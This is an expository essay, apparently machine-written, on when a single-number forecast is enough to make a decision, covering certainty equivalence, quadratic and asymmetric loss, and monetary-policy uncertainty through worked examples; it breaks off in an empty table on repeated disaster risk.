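# When a single-number forecast is enough for a decision: certainty equivalence, asymmetric loss and catastrophic risk

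## Forecasts, actions and losses: the terms and a running example

Many decisions depend on an unknown quantity, such as next winter's demand for gas or the height of the next flood. A *point forecast* is a single number given as the forecast of that quantity. A *predictive distribution* is the set of probabilities that a forecaster assigns to all its possible values. The distribution holds more information, because a forecaster can calculate the mean, median or any other summary from it but cannot recover it from the mean alone. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, helps determine how much of that extra information a decision maker needs.

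Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, holds that forecasts of an uncertain future should be probability distributions. He grants that many practical situations call for a single number, and lists decision making, market mechanisms, reporting requirements, communication and tradition among the reasons. Tradition is a weak reason, but decision making is a stronger one because an action is often itself a single number (a price, a dose, a tonnage of coal), and someone has to reduce the distribution to that number. There are several ways to do this, and they give different numbers.

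### A late supply ship

An expedition is about to leave for a remote coast, where a supply ship will join it. The ship will be late, and nobody knows by how much. Before departure the leader has to choose how many weeks of reserve food to carry to cover the delay, and once the party has left she cannot change the amount. Her forecaster gives her this predictive distribution:

| Delay of the ship | Probability |
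|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0.6 |
| 4 weeks | 0.3 |
| 20 weeks | 0.1 |

The long delay stands for the case in which ice closes the route and the ship has to wait for it to clear.

The *mean* is the average of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities. Here it is 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 20 = 1.2 + 1.2 + 2.0 = 4.4 weeks. Nearly half of that comes from the 20-week delay, which has a probability of one in ten. The ship will never be 4.4 weeks late, so a leader who packs 4.4 weeks of food will have 2.4 weeks too much, 0.4 weeks too much, or 15.6 weeks too little.

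The *mode*, the most probable value, is 2 weeks. A *quantile* is the value that the unknown quantity stays at or below with a stated probability, and the *median* is the 50 percent quantile. When the quantity can take only a few values, as here, the quantile is the smallest value at which the accumulated probability reaches the stated level. The chance of a delay of 2 weeks or less is 0.6, which exceeds 0.5, so the median is also 2 weeks. The chance of a delay of 4 weeks or less is 0.9, so the 90 percent quantile is 4 weeks. The 95 percent quantile is 20 weeks, so the answer is five times as large if the leader asks for 95 percent confidence instead of 90.

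The *variance* measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean, which here is 0.6 × (2 − 4.4)² + 0.3 × (4 − 4.4)² + 0.1 × (20 − 4.4)² = 3.456 + 0.048 + 24.336 = 27.84. The long delay accounts for about 87 percent of this total.

| Summary of the distribution | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean | 4.4 weeks |
| Median | 2 weeks |
| Mode | 2 weeks |
| 95 percent quantile | 20 weeks |
| Variance | 27.84 (weeks squared) |

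Suppose the leader now asks the forecaster for a single "best estimate" of the delay. Based on the same beliefs, the forecaster could honestly answer 2 or 4.4, or might answer 20 out of caution, thinking of the people who would go hungry.

### Why "how much food?" has no answer yet

In the first case, the landing place is a day's walk from a well-stocked trading post. If the party runs out of food, someone has to make a dull walk to the post and buy more. Every extra week of food is more weight to haul. The leader will therefore carry little, perhaps 2 weeks' worth or even less, and accept the risk of running out.

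Suppose the same expedition goes to a coast with no trading post and no game to hunt, in a ship with an empty hold. Carrying extra food is now almost no burden, but a shortage would kill people. The leader will therefore take 20 weeks of food, even though she puts the probability of bringing most of it home at 0.9.

The ship and the forecast are the same in both cases, but the cases differ in how bad it is to have food left over and how bad it is to run short. No amount of work on the forecast will settle how much to pack until somebody states both.

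A *loss function* states those costs formally, as a rule that gives the cost of each action for each outcome. When the action is a prediction, *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) describes the loss function as the cost to us of having made that prediction when a particular value occurs. The cost need not be money. Gneiting's general definition allows for "monetary or societal cost", and a loss function for the second coast would have to put a figure on starvation.

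### Expected loss, best action and excess loss

Write L(a, y) for the loss when the party carries *a* weeks of food and the ship is *y* weeks late. The leader does not know *y*, but she can average over it. The *expected loss* of an action is its loss in each outcome, multiplied by the probability of that outcome and added up:

J(a) = 0.6 × L(a, 2) + 0.3 × L(a, 4) + 0.1 × L(a, 20).

The *best action* is the action available to the leader that has the lowest expected loss under the predictive distribution. Statisticians call it the Bayes act. The *excess loss* of an action a is J(a) − J\*, where J(a) is the expected loss of a and J\* is the expected loss of the best action.

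A very simple loss function shows the three quantities at work. Let each week of leftover food cost 1 unit and each week of missing food also cost 1 unit. Carrying 4 weeks then costs 2 units if the ship is 2 weeks late, nothing if it is 4 weeks late and 16 units if it is 20 weeks late, and the expected loss is 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 16 = 2.8. The same sum for other amounts gives:

| Weeks of food carried | Expected loss | Excess loss |
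|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.40 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.40 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.80 | 0.40 |
| 4.4 | 3.12 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 15.60 | 13.20 |

The best action is to carry 2 weeks. Its expected loss is still 2.4, because the leader's packing does not affect when the ship arrives. Excess loss counts only what a poor choice of action adds to this unavoidable amount. It also differs from regret after the event. If the ship turns out to be 20 weeks late, the leader who carried 2 weeks loses 18 units and will wish she had packed more, but she chose correctly given the probabilities and losses she had at departure. If her forecaster's probabilities were wrong, the fault is in the forecast, and the definition of the best action does not correct for it.

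Some costs don't affect the choice. Gneiting points out that multiplying a loss function by a positive constant, or adding an amount that depends only on the outcome, doesn't change which forecast is optimal. In the food example, if the crew's wages come to 5 units for every week of delay, they add 5 × 4.4 = 22 units to every expected loss in the table, so 2 weeks remains the best amount and the excess losses don't change. The leader can leave out any cost that doesn't vary with what she packs, even if it is the largest item in her budget.

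The set of available actions matters. *Coherence is not enough* (2026), a paper on turning forecasts into decisions, describes a constrained action as the result of a predictive distribution, a loss and a feasible set (the actions open to the decision maker). Suppose that food comes only in sealed crates of ten weeks each. Under the loss function above, taking one crate has an expected loss of 7.6, taking two has 15.6 and taking none has 4.4. The best action is then to leave without any reserve. This is an absurd way to provision an expedition, and the fault lies in the loss function, which treats a week without food as no worse than a week's food carried home.

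### The same forecast under different measures of error

The expedition is an invented case with three outcomes. Gneiting demonstrates the same dependence on the loss function in a simulation that compares three forecasters of a volatile asset price over 100,000 daily forecasts. A "statistician" knows the process that generates the prices and forecasts the true mean for each day. The other two have no skill. An "optimist" forecasts 5 every day, and a "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05.

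When Gneiting scores them by average squared error, the statistician wins with 5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. By average absolute error, which uses the size of each error without squaring it, the pessimist wins narrowly with 0.96, against 0.97 for the statistician. By the error relative to the forecast, the optimist wins with 0.87, against 0.97 for the statistician. The optimist and the pessimist know nothing about the day's price, yet each can beat the statistician, who knows as much as anyone could, when the measure of error does not match the number she reports.

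Gneiting then adds a fourth forecaster, who knows what the statistician knows and also learns in advance which measure will apply. For absolute error, this forecaster reports the median, which in the simulation is 0.455 times the mean, and the average error falls to 0.86. For relative error, the best report is 2.366 times the mean, and the score falls to 0.75. The best point forecasts from this one distribution differ by a factor of five, and none of them describes the asset better than the others.

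He concludes that a request for a point forecast must be more specific than "your best prediction". The person asking must either state the loss function and let the forecaster find the number that minimises expected loss, or name the summary she wants, such as the mean or a particular quantile, and judge the forecaster by a measure that suits it.

### Certainty equivalence and certainty equivalents

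An old shortcut for choosing an action from a distribution is to plan as though the unknown quantity were sure to equal its mean. The lecture notes *Certainty equivalence* (2024) describe this for a one-time choice. The decision maker finds the action that would be best if the mean were the true value, then takes that action even though the true value is uncertain. For the expedition, this means planning for 4.4 weeks of food, the right amount if the ship were sure to be 4.4 weeks late.

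A decision problem has *certainty equivalence* if this procedure gives the best action. Whether it does depends on the loss function. If the loss is 1 unit for each week of error in either direction, the expedition's problem does not have certainty equivalence, because carrying 4.4 weeks has an excess loss of 0.72. It does if the loss is the square of the error, since 4.4 weeks is then the best amount to carry.

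A *certainty equivalent* is the sure amount that a person values the same as a gamble, which is a different concept from certainty equivalence. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) defines it as the sure amount with the same utility as the random one, where utility is a numerical scale of how much a person values each outcome. If a coin toss pays 100 or nothing, and a person's utility is the square root of the money received, the expected utility of the toss is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. A sure payment of 25 also has a utility of 5, so this person's certainty equivalent for the toss is 25, although the mean payment is 50.

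The expedition's leader has a certainty equivalent too. Suppose the shipping company offers to replace its unreliable ship with one that will be late by a guaranteed number of weeks, and the longest delay she would accept is 7 weeks. Her certainty equivalent is then 7 weeks, which measures how much she dislikes the gamble. It doesn't help her decide how much food to pack if the company withdraws the offer, because a party with 7 weeks of food will either have 5 or 3 weeks' worth left over or run out 13 weeks before the ship arrives.

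The literature has mixed the two names. Freixas (1990), *Certainty Equivalent*, a dictionary entry for economists, is about certainty equivalence, the conditions under which a decision under uncertainty has the same solution as a simpler problem under certainty. The publisher's record for a later edition, Freixas (2008), gives the title as *Certainty Equivalence*. Uncertainty can also matter for one idea and not for the other in the same problem. Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, note that in the decisions they study, uncertainty lowers the value that the decision maker can expect, so she would give something up to remove it, but she follows the same decision rule as she would without it.

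### When one number is enough

Suppose a second ship will be 4 weeks late with probability 0.6 and 5 weeks late with probability 0.4. Its mean delay is 4.4 weeks, the same as the first ship's, but its variance is 0.24 rather than 27.84. A leader whose loss is the square of the error carries 4.4 weeks of food for either ship, though she should prefer the second because her expected loss equals the variance. A leader whose loss is 1 unit per week of error carries 2 weeks of food for the first ship and 4 for the second. On the coast where people die if food runs short, a leader carries 20 weeks for the first ship and 5 for the second. A report that gives only the mean is of little use to these last two leaders, because the mean is the same for both ships but the right amounts of food are very different.

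*Optimality Criteria for Probabilistic Numerical Methods* (2019) observes the same thing in another setting: two distributions can lead to the same Bayes act and still represent the uncertainty very differently. The decision maker can ignore that difference when choosing this one action, but she may need all of that information for a different action or a different loss. *Coherence is not enough* warns that, where the mean does not suffice, acting on a point forecast "substitutes a report for the Bayes decision".

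The best amount of food is itself a single number that would be enough for the decision, but finding it requires both the whole distribution and the loss function. Forecasters often publish their numbers without knowing who will use them or what losses errors will cause those users. The useful question is therefore when a summary computed from the distribution alone, such as the mean, the median or another quantile, leads to the same action as the full distribution, and how large the excess loss is when it does not.

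## Quadratic loss: why the mean is enough

Quadratic loss is the square of the error. A leader who carries ten weeks' too much or too little food loses a hundred times as much as one who misses by a week, and the direction of the miss makes no difference. Under this loss, the mean of the predictive distribution gives the best action, whatever its shape.

### How the variance drops out

Let *m* be the mean of the unknown quantity *y*, and let *a* be the action. The error y − a is the sum of two parts, y − m and m − a. Squaring the sum gives

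(y − a)² = (y − m)² + 2(m − a)(y − m) + (m − a)².

Now average each term over the predictive distribution. The average of the first is the variance. The second averages to zero, because m − a is a fixed number and the deviations of *y* above and below its own mean cancel. The third does not contain *y* at all. The expected loss is therefore

J(a) = variance + (a − m)².

The leader controls only *a*, and *a* appears only in the squared distance from the mean. The best action is a = m, and the excess loss of any other action is (a − m)². The distribution may be lopsided or have several peaks, as long as its variance is finite. For the expedition, with its mean delay of 4.4 weeks, the formula gives:

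| Weeks of food carried | Variance | Squared distance from the mean | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.84 | 19.36 | 47.20 |
| 2 | 27.84 | 5.76 | 33.60 |
| 4 | 27.84 | 0.16 | 28.00 |
| 4.4 | 27.84 | 0 | 27.84 |
| 20 | 27.84 | 243.36 | 271.20 |

A direct calculation for 2 weeks gives the same result. The loss is 0 with probability 0.6, 4 units with probability 0.3 and 18² = 324 units with probability 0.1, so the expected loss is 1.2 + 32.4 = 33.6 units.

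A forecast of "4.4 weeks" alone gives this leader enough to rank every amount she might carry, even if food comes only in ten-week crates. No crates is 4.4 weeks from the mean and one crate is 5.6 weeks from it, so she takes none. If she can carry any amount, a half-week error in the mean raises her expected loss by 0.25 units, while an error in the variance alone doesn't raise it.

The forecaster does have to average the right quantity. In *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory*, van de Water and Willems (1981) point out that "replace the unknown by its mean" is ambiguous, because the mean of a square differs from the square of the mean. Suppose the forecaster works with the square root of the delay, perhaps because his statistical model fits better that way. The mean of the square root is about 1.896, and squaring it gives 3.59 weeks instead of 4.4. A leader who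 packs for a delay of 3.59 weeks has an excess loss of 0.65, although both numbers come from the same beliefs. The definition they propose avoids this problem by averaging the actions that would be best for each possible value of the unknown. With quadratic loss, the best action for a known delay is to pack for exactly that delay, so the average is 4.4 weeks however the forecaster writes his model.

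### A sequence of decisions

Unlike the expedition's leader, who chooses once, a factory manager decides every month how much to produce, and each decision affects later ones. Research on production planning in the 1950s extended the result to such sequences of decisions. Klein, in *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies*, describes how Herbert Simon and his colleagues at the Carnegie Institute of Technology worked on the problem under contracts from the US Air Force and Navy. One of their test cases was a paint plant that regularly made and stocked about 1,500 items, most of them with strongly seasonal sales. The sponsors wanted a rule that a middle manager could set up in a few hours with a desk calculator, and that someone without mathematical training could recalculate in five minutes each month.

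Quadratic costs made such a rule possible. In his earlier work for the Air Force, Simon had asked which cost functions would suit a calculation method engineers already used, and he concluded that the cost had to be quadratic, so the choice was partly a matter of convenience. Nothing in Klein's history suggests that a surplus of paint really cost the same as an equal shortage.

A two-month example shows how the result works. A manager has to deliver an order at the end of next month. She will learn its size, D, only when next month begins, and for now she thinks 80 and 120 units equally likely. She can make part of the order now and the rest next month, and each month's cost is the square of that month's output. If she knew D, she would make half of it in each month. Since she does not, the expected cost of making *u* units now is

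u² + (100 − u)² + 400,

where 100 is the mean of D and 400 is its variance. The minimum is at u = 50, exactly what she would make if she were sure that the order would be for 100 units. The uncertainty raises her expected cost from 5,000 to 5,400 but leaves this month's output alone.

Next month the manager will make either 30 or 70 units, not the 50 that a plan based on the mean would have scheduled. *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning* (Theil, 1957), published a year after Simon's theorem, compares two strategies for choosing each period's action from the information available at that time. One maximises expected utility, and the other treats every unknown as if it equalled its mean. Theil proved that, under certain conditions, both strategies have the same first action. The manager can therefore act on means as long as she recalculates with new means when she gets new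 information.

The conditions, as Hansen and Sargent state them, concern three parts of the problem:

- The objective is quadratic in the state (the quantities that describe the current situation, such as the stock of paint) and in the action.
- The dynamics are linear, so next period's state is a weighted sum of this period's state, the action and outside influences such as demand.
- The shocks are additive. They have a mean of zero, the decision maker knows their distribution, and her actions do not influence them.

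Hansen and Sargent also assume that the shocks follow a normal distribution. Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, note that in problems with discrete periods the result holds without this assumption, although the best forecast may then be a more complicated function of the observations.

Under these conditions the decision maker can work in two steps. She first solves the problem as if she knew the whole future path of the outside influences, which gives her a rule for acting on any such path. She then puts her mean forecasts into the rule in place of the path. The first step uses her costs and the way her actions affect the state, and requires no probabilities. The second uses only the process that generates the outside influences. As *Certainty equivalence* explains, if that process changes, she needs to redo only the forecasts, not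 the rule.

The steps separate because the derivative of a square is linear. At the best action, the expected effect of a small change on total cost is zero. In the example, making more now changes the cost at the rate 2u − 2(D − u). This is linear in D, so its average depends only on the mean of D. The same is true when payoffs are linear in the unknown quantity. If costs rose with the cube of output, the derivative would contain D², whose average includes the variance. The manager would then need to know how uncertain the order was before choosing this month's output.

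Because of this separation, a forecasting office can publish means without knowing its users' loss functions, provided every user faces a linear-quadratic problem.

### A numerical case

The lecture notes *Certainty equivalence* include an example with an unlimited number of periods. A decision maker wants to keep a quantity *y* close to zero. Left alone, *y* shrinks by a tenth each period, and she can also push it with an action *u*:

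next y = 0.9y + u + σε,

where ε is a random shock with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ sets the level of noise. Each period costs y² + u². The discount factor is 0.95, so a cost counts for 5 percent less with every period that it lies in the future.

Suppose that the lowest expected total cost from a starting value *y* has the form Py² + d, with two constants P and d still to find. The expected cost from the next period on is then

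P × (0.9y + u)² + Pσ² + d.

This is the same split into a squared mean and a variance as in the one-time choice, and σ² again stands apart from the action. Minimising u² + 0.95P(0.9y + u)² gives u = −Fy, where

F = 0.855P / (1 + 0.95P).

Putting this action back into the cost gives an equation for P alone:

P = 1 + 0.7695P / (1 + 0.95P).

Its positive solution is P ≈ 1.472, which makes F ≈ 0.525. In each period the decision maker offsets a little over half of the current deviation. Neither equation contains σ. The noise enters only through the constant, which satisfies d = 0.95(Pσ² + d), so that d = 19Pσ² ≈ 27.97σ². From a starting value of 10, the results are:

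| Noise level σ | First action | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5.25 | 147.2 |
| 1 | −5.25 | 175.2 |
| 2 | −5.25 | 259.1 |
| 3 | −5.25 | 399.0 |

The loss is nearly three times as high at the highest noise level as it is without noise, but the decision maker takes exactly the same action.

### Choosing an action and valuing the situation

The mean therefore determines the best action within a problem, but not the expected loss from taking it. That loss matters when the decision maker can opt out. Suppose the expedition's leader can call off the voyage for a loss of 10 units. With the original ship, sailing has an expected loss of 27.84 even when she packs the best amount of food, so she should stay at home. With the ship that will be 4 or 5 weeks late, the expected loss of sailing is 0.24, so she should go. The mean is the same for both ships, so a forecaster who reports only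 the mean tells her how much food to load but doesn't help her decide whether to sail.

The variance also matters if her own choices can change it. If she has the less predictable ship and hiring the other one would cost 20 units, her expected loss is 27.84 if she keeps her ship and 20.24 if she switches, so she switches. The variance in J(a) = variance + (a − m)² doesn't affect the choice only because it is the same for every available action.

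### When the effect of the action is uncertain

An action often changes the variance because nobody knows exactly how strong its effect will be. In *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (1967), the economist William Brainard found that the best economic policy then differs significantly from the best policy under certainty. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), a Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper, describes his original model, in which a policy maker has one instrument, does not know how effective it is, and wants to minimise the squared deviation of one variable from its target.

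Suppose that the variable is a distance G from its target. An action *i* closes θi of the gap, where the multiplier θ has mean *m* and variance s². A separate shock with mean zero and variance *v* adds to the result. If the multiplier and the shock are independent, the expected squared deviation is

(G − mi)² + s²i² + v.

The variance of the shock, *v*, drops out as before. The term s²i² does not, because a larger action magnifies any error about the multiplier. The best action is

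i = mG / (m² + s²) = (G / m) × m² / (m² + s²).

The certainty-equivalent action, which treats the multiplier as equal to its mean, is G/m. The best action is smaller by the factor m²/(m² + s²). With a gap of 10 and a mean multiplier of 1, the formula gives these values, leaving out *v*:

| Standard deviation of the multiplier, s | Best action | Expected loss of the best action | Expected loss of acting on the mean (i = 10) |
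|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 20 | 25 |
| 1 | 5 | 50 | 100 |

Ignoring the uncertainty adds little to the loss when the standard deviation is half the mean, but doubles the loss when the two are equal. Alan Blinder, speaking as a central banker, turned the result into a rule of thumb, quoted in *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy*, which is to work out the right response ignoring uncertainty, "and then do less".

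Central banks took an interest because they tend to move interest rates in small steps, and uncertainty is the usual explanation. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Monetary Policy* (2000), from the same bank, points out that most policy models combined a quadratic objective with a linear economy and additive shocks. In such a model, uncertainty about future shocks cannot make policy more gradual. A Bank of England working paper, *Uncertainty and Simple Monetary Policy Rules* (1999), compared the two kinds of uncertainty in a five-equation model of the British economy. More additive uncertainty did not change how strongly policy should respond to shocks, but more uncertainty about multipliers weakened the best response, as Brainard's formula implies.

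The weaker response is not a general law. Williams (2015), in *Model Uncertainty and Robust Control in Monetary Policy*, a set of lecture slides, shows that it depends on the multiplier and the shock being independent. If they have covariance *c*, with a positive shock making the gap wider, the best action in the model above becomes (mG + c)/(m² + s²). With s = 0.5 and c = 3, the policy maker should choose 10.4, slightly more than if she were certain of the multiplier. The instrument is then strongest on the occasions when the gap turns out widest, so it works partly as insurance. (The slides attach the stronger response to a negative covariance, but multiplying out the square gives the opposite sign.)

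Under certainty equivalence, a central bank can compare policies by their mean forecasts of inflation and output, a practice known as mean forecast targeting. *Monetary Policy with Model Uncertainty* (Svensson and Williams, 2007) examines a wider class of problems, in which the economy switches at random between several linear models. The models may differ, for example, in how persistent inflation is or how people form expectations. Certainty equivalence then fails in general, so Svensson and Williams replace mean forecasts with "distribution forecast targeting", in which the bank compares whole predictive distributions. Their algorithm finds the best policy and produces the distributions as fan charts, which show a widening band of possible paths.

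An example with two equally likely models shows the difference. The multiplier is 0.5 in one model and 1.5 in the other, and the gap is 10. An action of 10 leaves deviations of 5 and −5, so the mean forecast is on target and the expected squared deviation is 25. An action of 8 leaves deviations of 6 and −2, so the mean forecast misses the target by 2, but the expected squared deviation is 20. A bank that chose its policy by checking whether the mean forecast hit the target would reject the better action. This failure comes entirely from the uncertain multiplier, since the bank's loss function is still quadratic.

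Mean forecasts are still enough when the main uncertainty is about additive shocks. Svensson and Williams note in their slides on the paper that certainty equivalence holds in this case, and that broader uncertainty complicates policy design. In practice, whether a bank can rely on mean forecasts depends on how much of its uncertainty is about the effects of its own actions.

### When actions produce information

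Brainard's policy maker acts only once. If she acted repeatedly and the multiplier stayed the same, the result of each nonzero action would give her evidence about the multiplier, and larger actions would give her better evidence. In *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control*, Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974) say that an action has a dual effect when it changes both the state and the uncertainty about the state. They distinguish policies that adapt passively, by using information as it arrives, from policies that adapt actively, by considering how today's action will affect what the decision maker knows later.

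The dual effect works against the caution in Brainard's formula. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976) name both forces in the title of *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, which studies systems with unknown parameters. In these systems, probing means acting partly to learn. But MacRae (1972), in *Linear Decision with Experimentation*, found that a decision maker who values information does not always act more strongly than one who ignores it.

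MacRae used a four-period problem in which the multiplier's true value was uncertain, with a mean of −0.5. Her decision maker gave equal weight to keeping the state and the action near zero. She calculated the first action under three approaches. The first treated the multiplier as equal to its mean, the second allowed for its variance but ignored learning, and the third allowed for both variance and learning. Her figures for the third approach are approximate because the exact problem has no general closed-form solution.

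| Initial variance of the multiplier | Acting on the mean | Cautious, ignoring learning | Allowing for learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.562 | 2.524 | 2.449 |
| 1.0 | 3.562 | 1.929 | 1.923 |
| 2.0 | 3.562 | 1.302 | 1.446 |

With the largest initial variance, the decision maker who allows for learning acts more strongly than the cautious one, as one would expect from the idea of probing. With the smaller variances she acts slightly less strongly. MacRae's explanation is that she will learn about her instrument even without deliberately experimenting, so she can do less now and make up for it once she knows more. This learning is quick, since under the paper's updating formula a first-period action of 2.449 cuts the variance of the multiplier from 0.5 to about 0.03. A longer horizon strengthens the incentive to wait. With sixteen periods and an initial variance of 0.5, the first action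 is 2.705 if she allows for learning and 3.016 if she does not.

In all of these cases, acting on the mean calls for a much larger first action than either alternative, while the two alternatives differ from each other by at most about 11 percent. Most of the damage from using the mean in MacRae's example therefore comes from ignoring the uncertainty about the multiplier rather than the chance to learn.

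Bar-Shalom and Tse also offered a general test for when learning matters in problems with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and imperfect measurements of the state. According to their theorem, as restated by Derpich and Yüksel, certainty equivalence holds for every choice of cost weights if and only if the decision maker's actions do not affect the variance of her errors in estimating the state. Derpich and Yüksel found a mistake in the proof of the "only if" half. Certainty equivalence can hold even when actions do affect that variance.

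Their counterexample uses a sensor that gives no reading in odd-numbered periods and shows only whether the state is positive or negative in even-numbered ones. The decision maker's initial mean estimate of the state is zero, so the certainty-equivalent action is to do nothing. The sign is most informative when the distribution is centred on zero, and doing nothing keeps it there. The best action for control is therefore also the best for learning. Such coincidences are probably rare outside constructed examples, but because they can occur, a dual effect is a reason to check whether the mean is enough, not proof that it isn't.

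### Limits on later actions

A limit on today's action does no harm in a one-time choice, as the food crate example showed. Limits on later actions cause more trouble. Suppose the factory manager, whose order will be for 80 or 120 units, can make at most 60 next month. If she plans for an order of 100, she makes 50 now and schedules 50 for next month, so the limit seems irrelevant. But if the order is for 120, she will need 70 next month and fall 10 short.

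If she has to fill the order in every case, she must make at least 60 units now. Her best choice is exactly 60, and next month she makes 20 or 60 more. The expected cost is 3,600 + (400 + 3,600)/2 = 5,600, compared with 5,400 without the limit. Her costs in each month are still quadratic, the dynamics are still linear and the uncertainty is still additive. But the cost of carrying on from a given position is no longer quadratic, because she cannot meet a large order from some positions.

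The manager cannot detect this problem from the mean alone, because the limit does not bind when the order equals its mean. She also needs to know the largest order she may face. If the two possible orders had been 95 and 105, with the same mean of 100, making 50 units now would still have been the best choice. An irreversible step also limits later actions, so certainty equivalence fails for the same reason.

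### When the decision maker distrusts the model

The cases so far assume that the decision maker can put probabilities on what she does not know. Hansen and Sargent consider one who has a model of the outside influences but suspects that it is wrong in ways she cannot describe. She wants a rule that performs tolerably across a range of models close to her own. To find it, she imagines an opponent who shifts the mean of each shock to hurt her, but who faces a penalty that grows with the square of the shift. A parameter θ (unrelated to the multiplier above) sets the size of the penalty. A large θ means that she trusts her model, since the penalty then deters the opponent from making big shifts.

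Hansen and Sargent prove that a form of certainty equivalence still holds when a decision maker plans against a hypothetical opponent who distorts her model. She first optimises as if the future were known, as in the ordinary case. She then replaces her own mean forecasts with forecasts from the distorted model that the opponent would choose, and acts on them as an ordinary decision maker would act on means.

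The variance now affects what she does. Applying the method of Hansen and Sargent to the earlier numerical case gives the following values of F, the share of the current deviation that she offsets in each period:

| Trust in the model, θ | F when σ = 1 | F when σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| 30 | 0.538 | 0.580 |
| 10 | 0.565 | 0.744 |

A policy maker acts more strongly the less she trusts the model and the noisier it is, which is the opposite of Brainard's advice. Williams shows both results in one example, in which she can lower unemployment by accepting inflation, and her loss rises with the square of each. If inflation has a known multiplier of 1, she responds to each unit of unemployment with 0.5 units of inflation. A variance of 1 in the multiplier reduces the response to 0.33. If she knows the multiplier but distrusts the rest of the model, with θ = 3, the response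 rises to 0.6. How she should allow for uncertainty therefore depends on what she is uncertain about.

A rule designed to guard against one kind of error can also do badly against another. Williams reports work he did with Alexei Onatski on a small model of the US economy. They derived the rule that gives the most protection against unspecified errors in the model, and it was very aggressive. When they let the model's estimated coefficients vary within a 20 percent confidence region, a fairly narrow range around the best estimates, the rule destabilised the model economy for some values in that range.

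It can be hard to tell from people's choices alone whether they distrust a forecast or are just more patient. Hansen and Sargent apply their method to a household that decides how much to save, using figures based on postwar US data. Distrust of its income forecasts leads the household to save more at first, so its consumption tends to rise over time. A household that fully trusts the same forecasts but is more patient, with a discount factor of 0.9995 instead of 0.9971, saves and consumes in exactly the same way.

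The robust version is much less convenient for a forecaster than the original theorem. The distorted forecast depends on what would hurt the decision maker most, and therefore on her costs. A forecasting office would need to know those costs to calculate it, and a planner with different costs would need a different forecast. If the office published one planner's distorted forecast as its estimate of the mean, every other user would be acting on a number that nobody believed to be the mean.

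## Other decisions for which one number is enough

Under quadratic loss, the mean is enough to choose an action, whatever the shape of the distribution. A single number is also enough for several kinds of decision in which the loss is not quadratic, and in some of these it determines the expected loss as well as the action.

### Payoffs that are linear in the unknown quantity

Suppose the expedition's leader needs a guard for her stores until the ship arrives. One guard charges 3 units for every week of delay, and another charges a flat fee of 12. Each guard's cost is a straight-line function of the delay, so its average is the cost at the average delay. With a mean delay of 4.4 weeks, the weekly guard's expected cost is 3 × 4.4 = 13.2 units, and the leader should choose the flat fee. The variance of the delay doesn't matter. Because the mean also gives her the expected cost, she can use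 it to decide whether to hire a guard at all.

For the mean delay to be enough, cost has to be linear in the delay over every delay that could happen. If the weekly guard caps his bill at eight weeks' pay, he costs 6, 12 or 24 units, with an expected cost of 9.6, and the leader should hire him. The cap doesn't apply at the mean delay, so a leader who looked only at the mean would still pay the flat fee, with an excess loss of 2.4.

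Cressie (2022), in *Decisions, decisions, decisions in an uncertain environment*, warns statisticians that putting the best prediction of a quantity into a function does not give the best prediction of the function's value unless the function is linear. Whether a quantity exceeds a threshold, for example, is a nonlinear function of that quantity. An agency deciding whether to evacuate a town therefore needs the chance that the river will top its banks, which it can't work out from the mean water level.

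A cost can also be linear in each of two unknown quantities and still have an expected value that depends on more than their means. *Coherence is not enough* uses unemployment as an example. There are two equally likely scenarios: 10 of 100 workers are unemployed in one, and 40 of 200 in the other. The mean rate is 15 percent and the mean labour force is 150, so a benefits office that multiplies the two expects 22.5 claims. The true mean is 25, because the rate is higher in the scenario with more workers. The difference of 2.5 is the covariance of the rate and the labour force.

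### A single yes-or-no event

If an event either happens or doesn't, its probability also determines the chance that it won't happen. That one number is therefore the whole predictive distribution, and it is enough for any loss function. Resources for the Future's *Value of Science 203* gives the example of an outdoor fundraiser that makes $1,000 in dry weather and loses $1,000 if it rains. With a 20 percent chance of rain, its expected value is 0.8 × $1,000 − 0.2 × $1,000 = $600. The fundraiser breaks even at a 50 percent chance of rain, so the organiser should go ahead whenever the chance is lower than that.

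She may be unsure of the probability itself. Suppose she trusts two meteorologists equally, and one rules out rain while the other puts the chance at 40 percent. The fundraiser's expected payoff is $1,000 if the first is right and $200 if the second is, which averages $600, the same as before. The expected payoff is linear in the probability, so she needs only the mean of the possible probabilities.

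*When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* argues that describing uncertainty about probabilities has no value when the decision maker must take a final action based on the information she has now, although official guidance on risk assessment often urges analysts to describe it.

Suppose instead that the organiser can wait until she learns which meteorologist is right, and can then cancel at no cost. She would go ahead in either case, so waiting gains her nothing. Now suppose that her 20 percent comes from a three-in-four credence that rain is impossible and a one-in-four credence that its chance is 80 percent. She would cancel if she learned that the chance was 80 percent, so waiting raises the expected value by $150, to 0.75 × $1,000 = $750. Both sets of beliefs lead to the same choice if she has to decide today, but only the second gives her a reason to wait.

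### Repeated exposure to the same risk

Doubt about a probability also matters when one decision covers many exposures. Suppose a machine's chance of causing a disaster is either zero or 2 in a million per use, and an engineer considers the two rates equally likely. For one use, her probability of disaster is the mean, 1 in a million.

For a million uses, she has to calculate the chance of at least one disaster under each rate and then average the results. The chance is zero under the zero rate and 1 − (1 − 0.000002)^1,000,000, or about 86 percent, under the higher rate, so the average is about 43 percent. If she puts the mean rate into the formula instead, she gets 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63 percent.

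| Number of uses | Chance of at least one disaster, averaging over the two rates | The same chance, inserting the mean rate |
|---|---|---|
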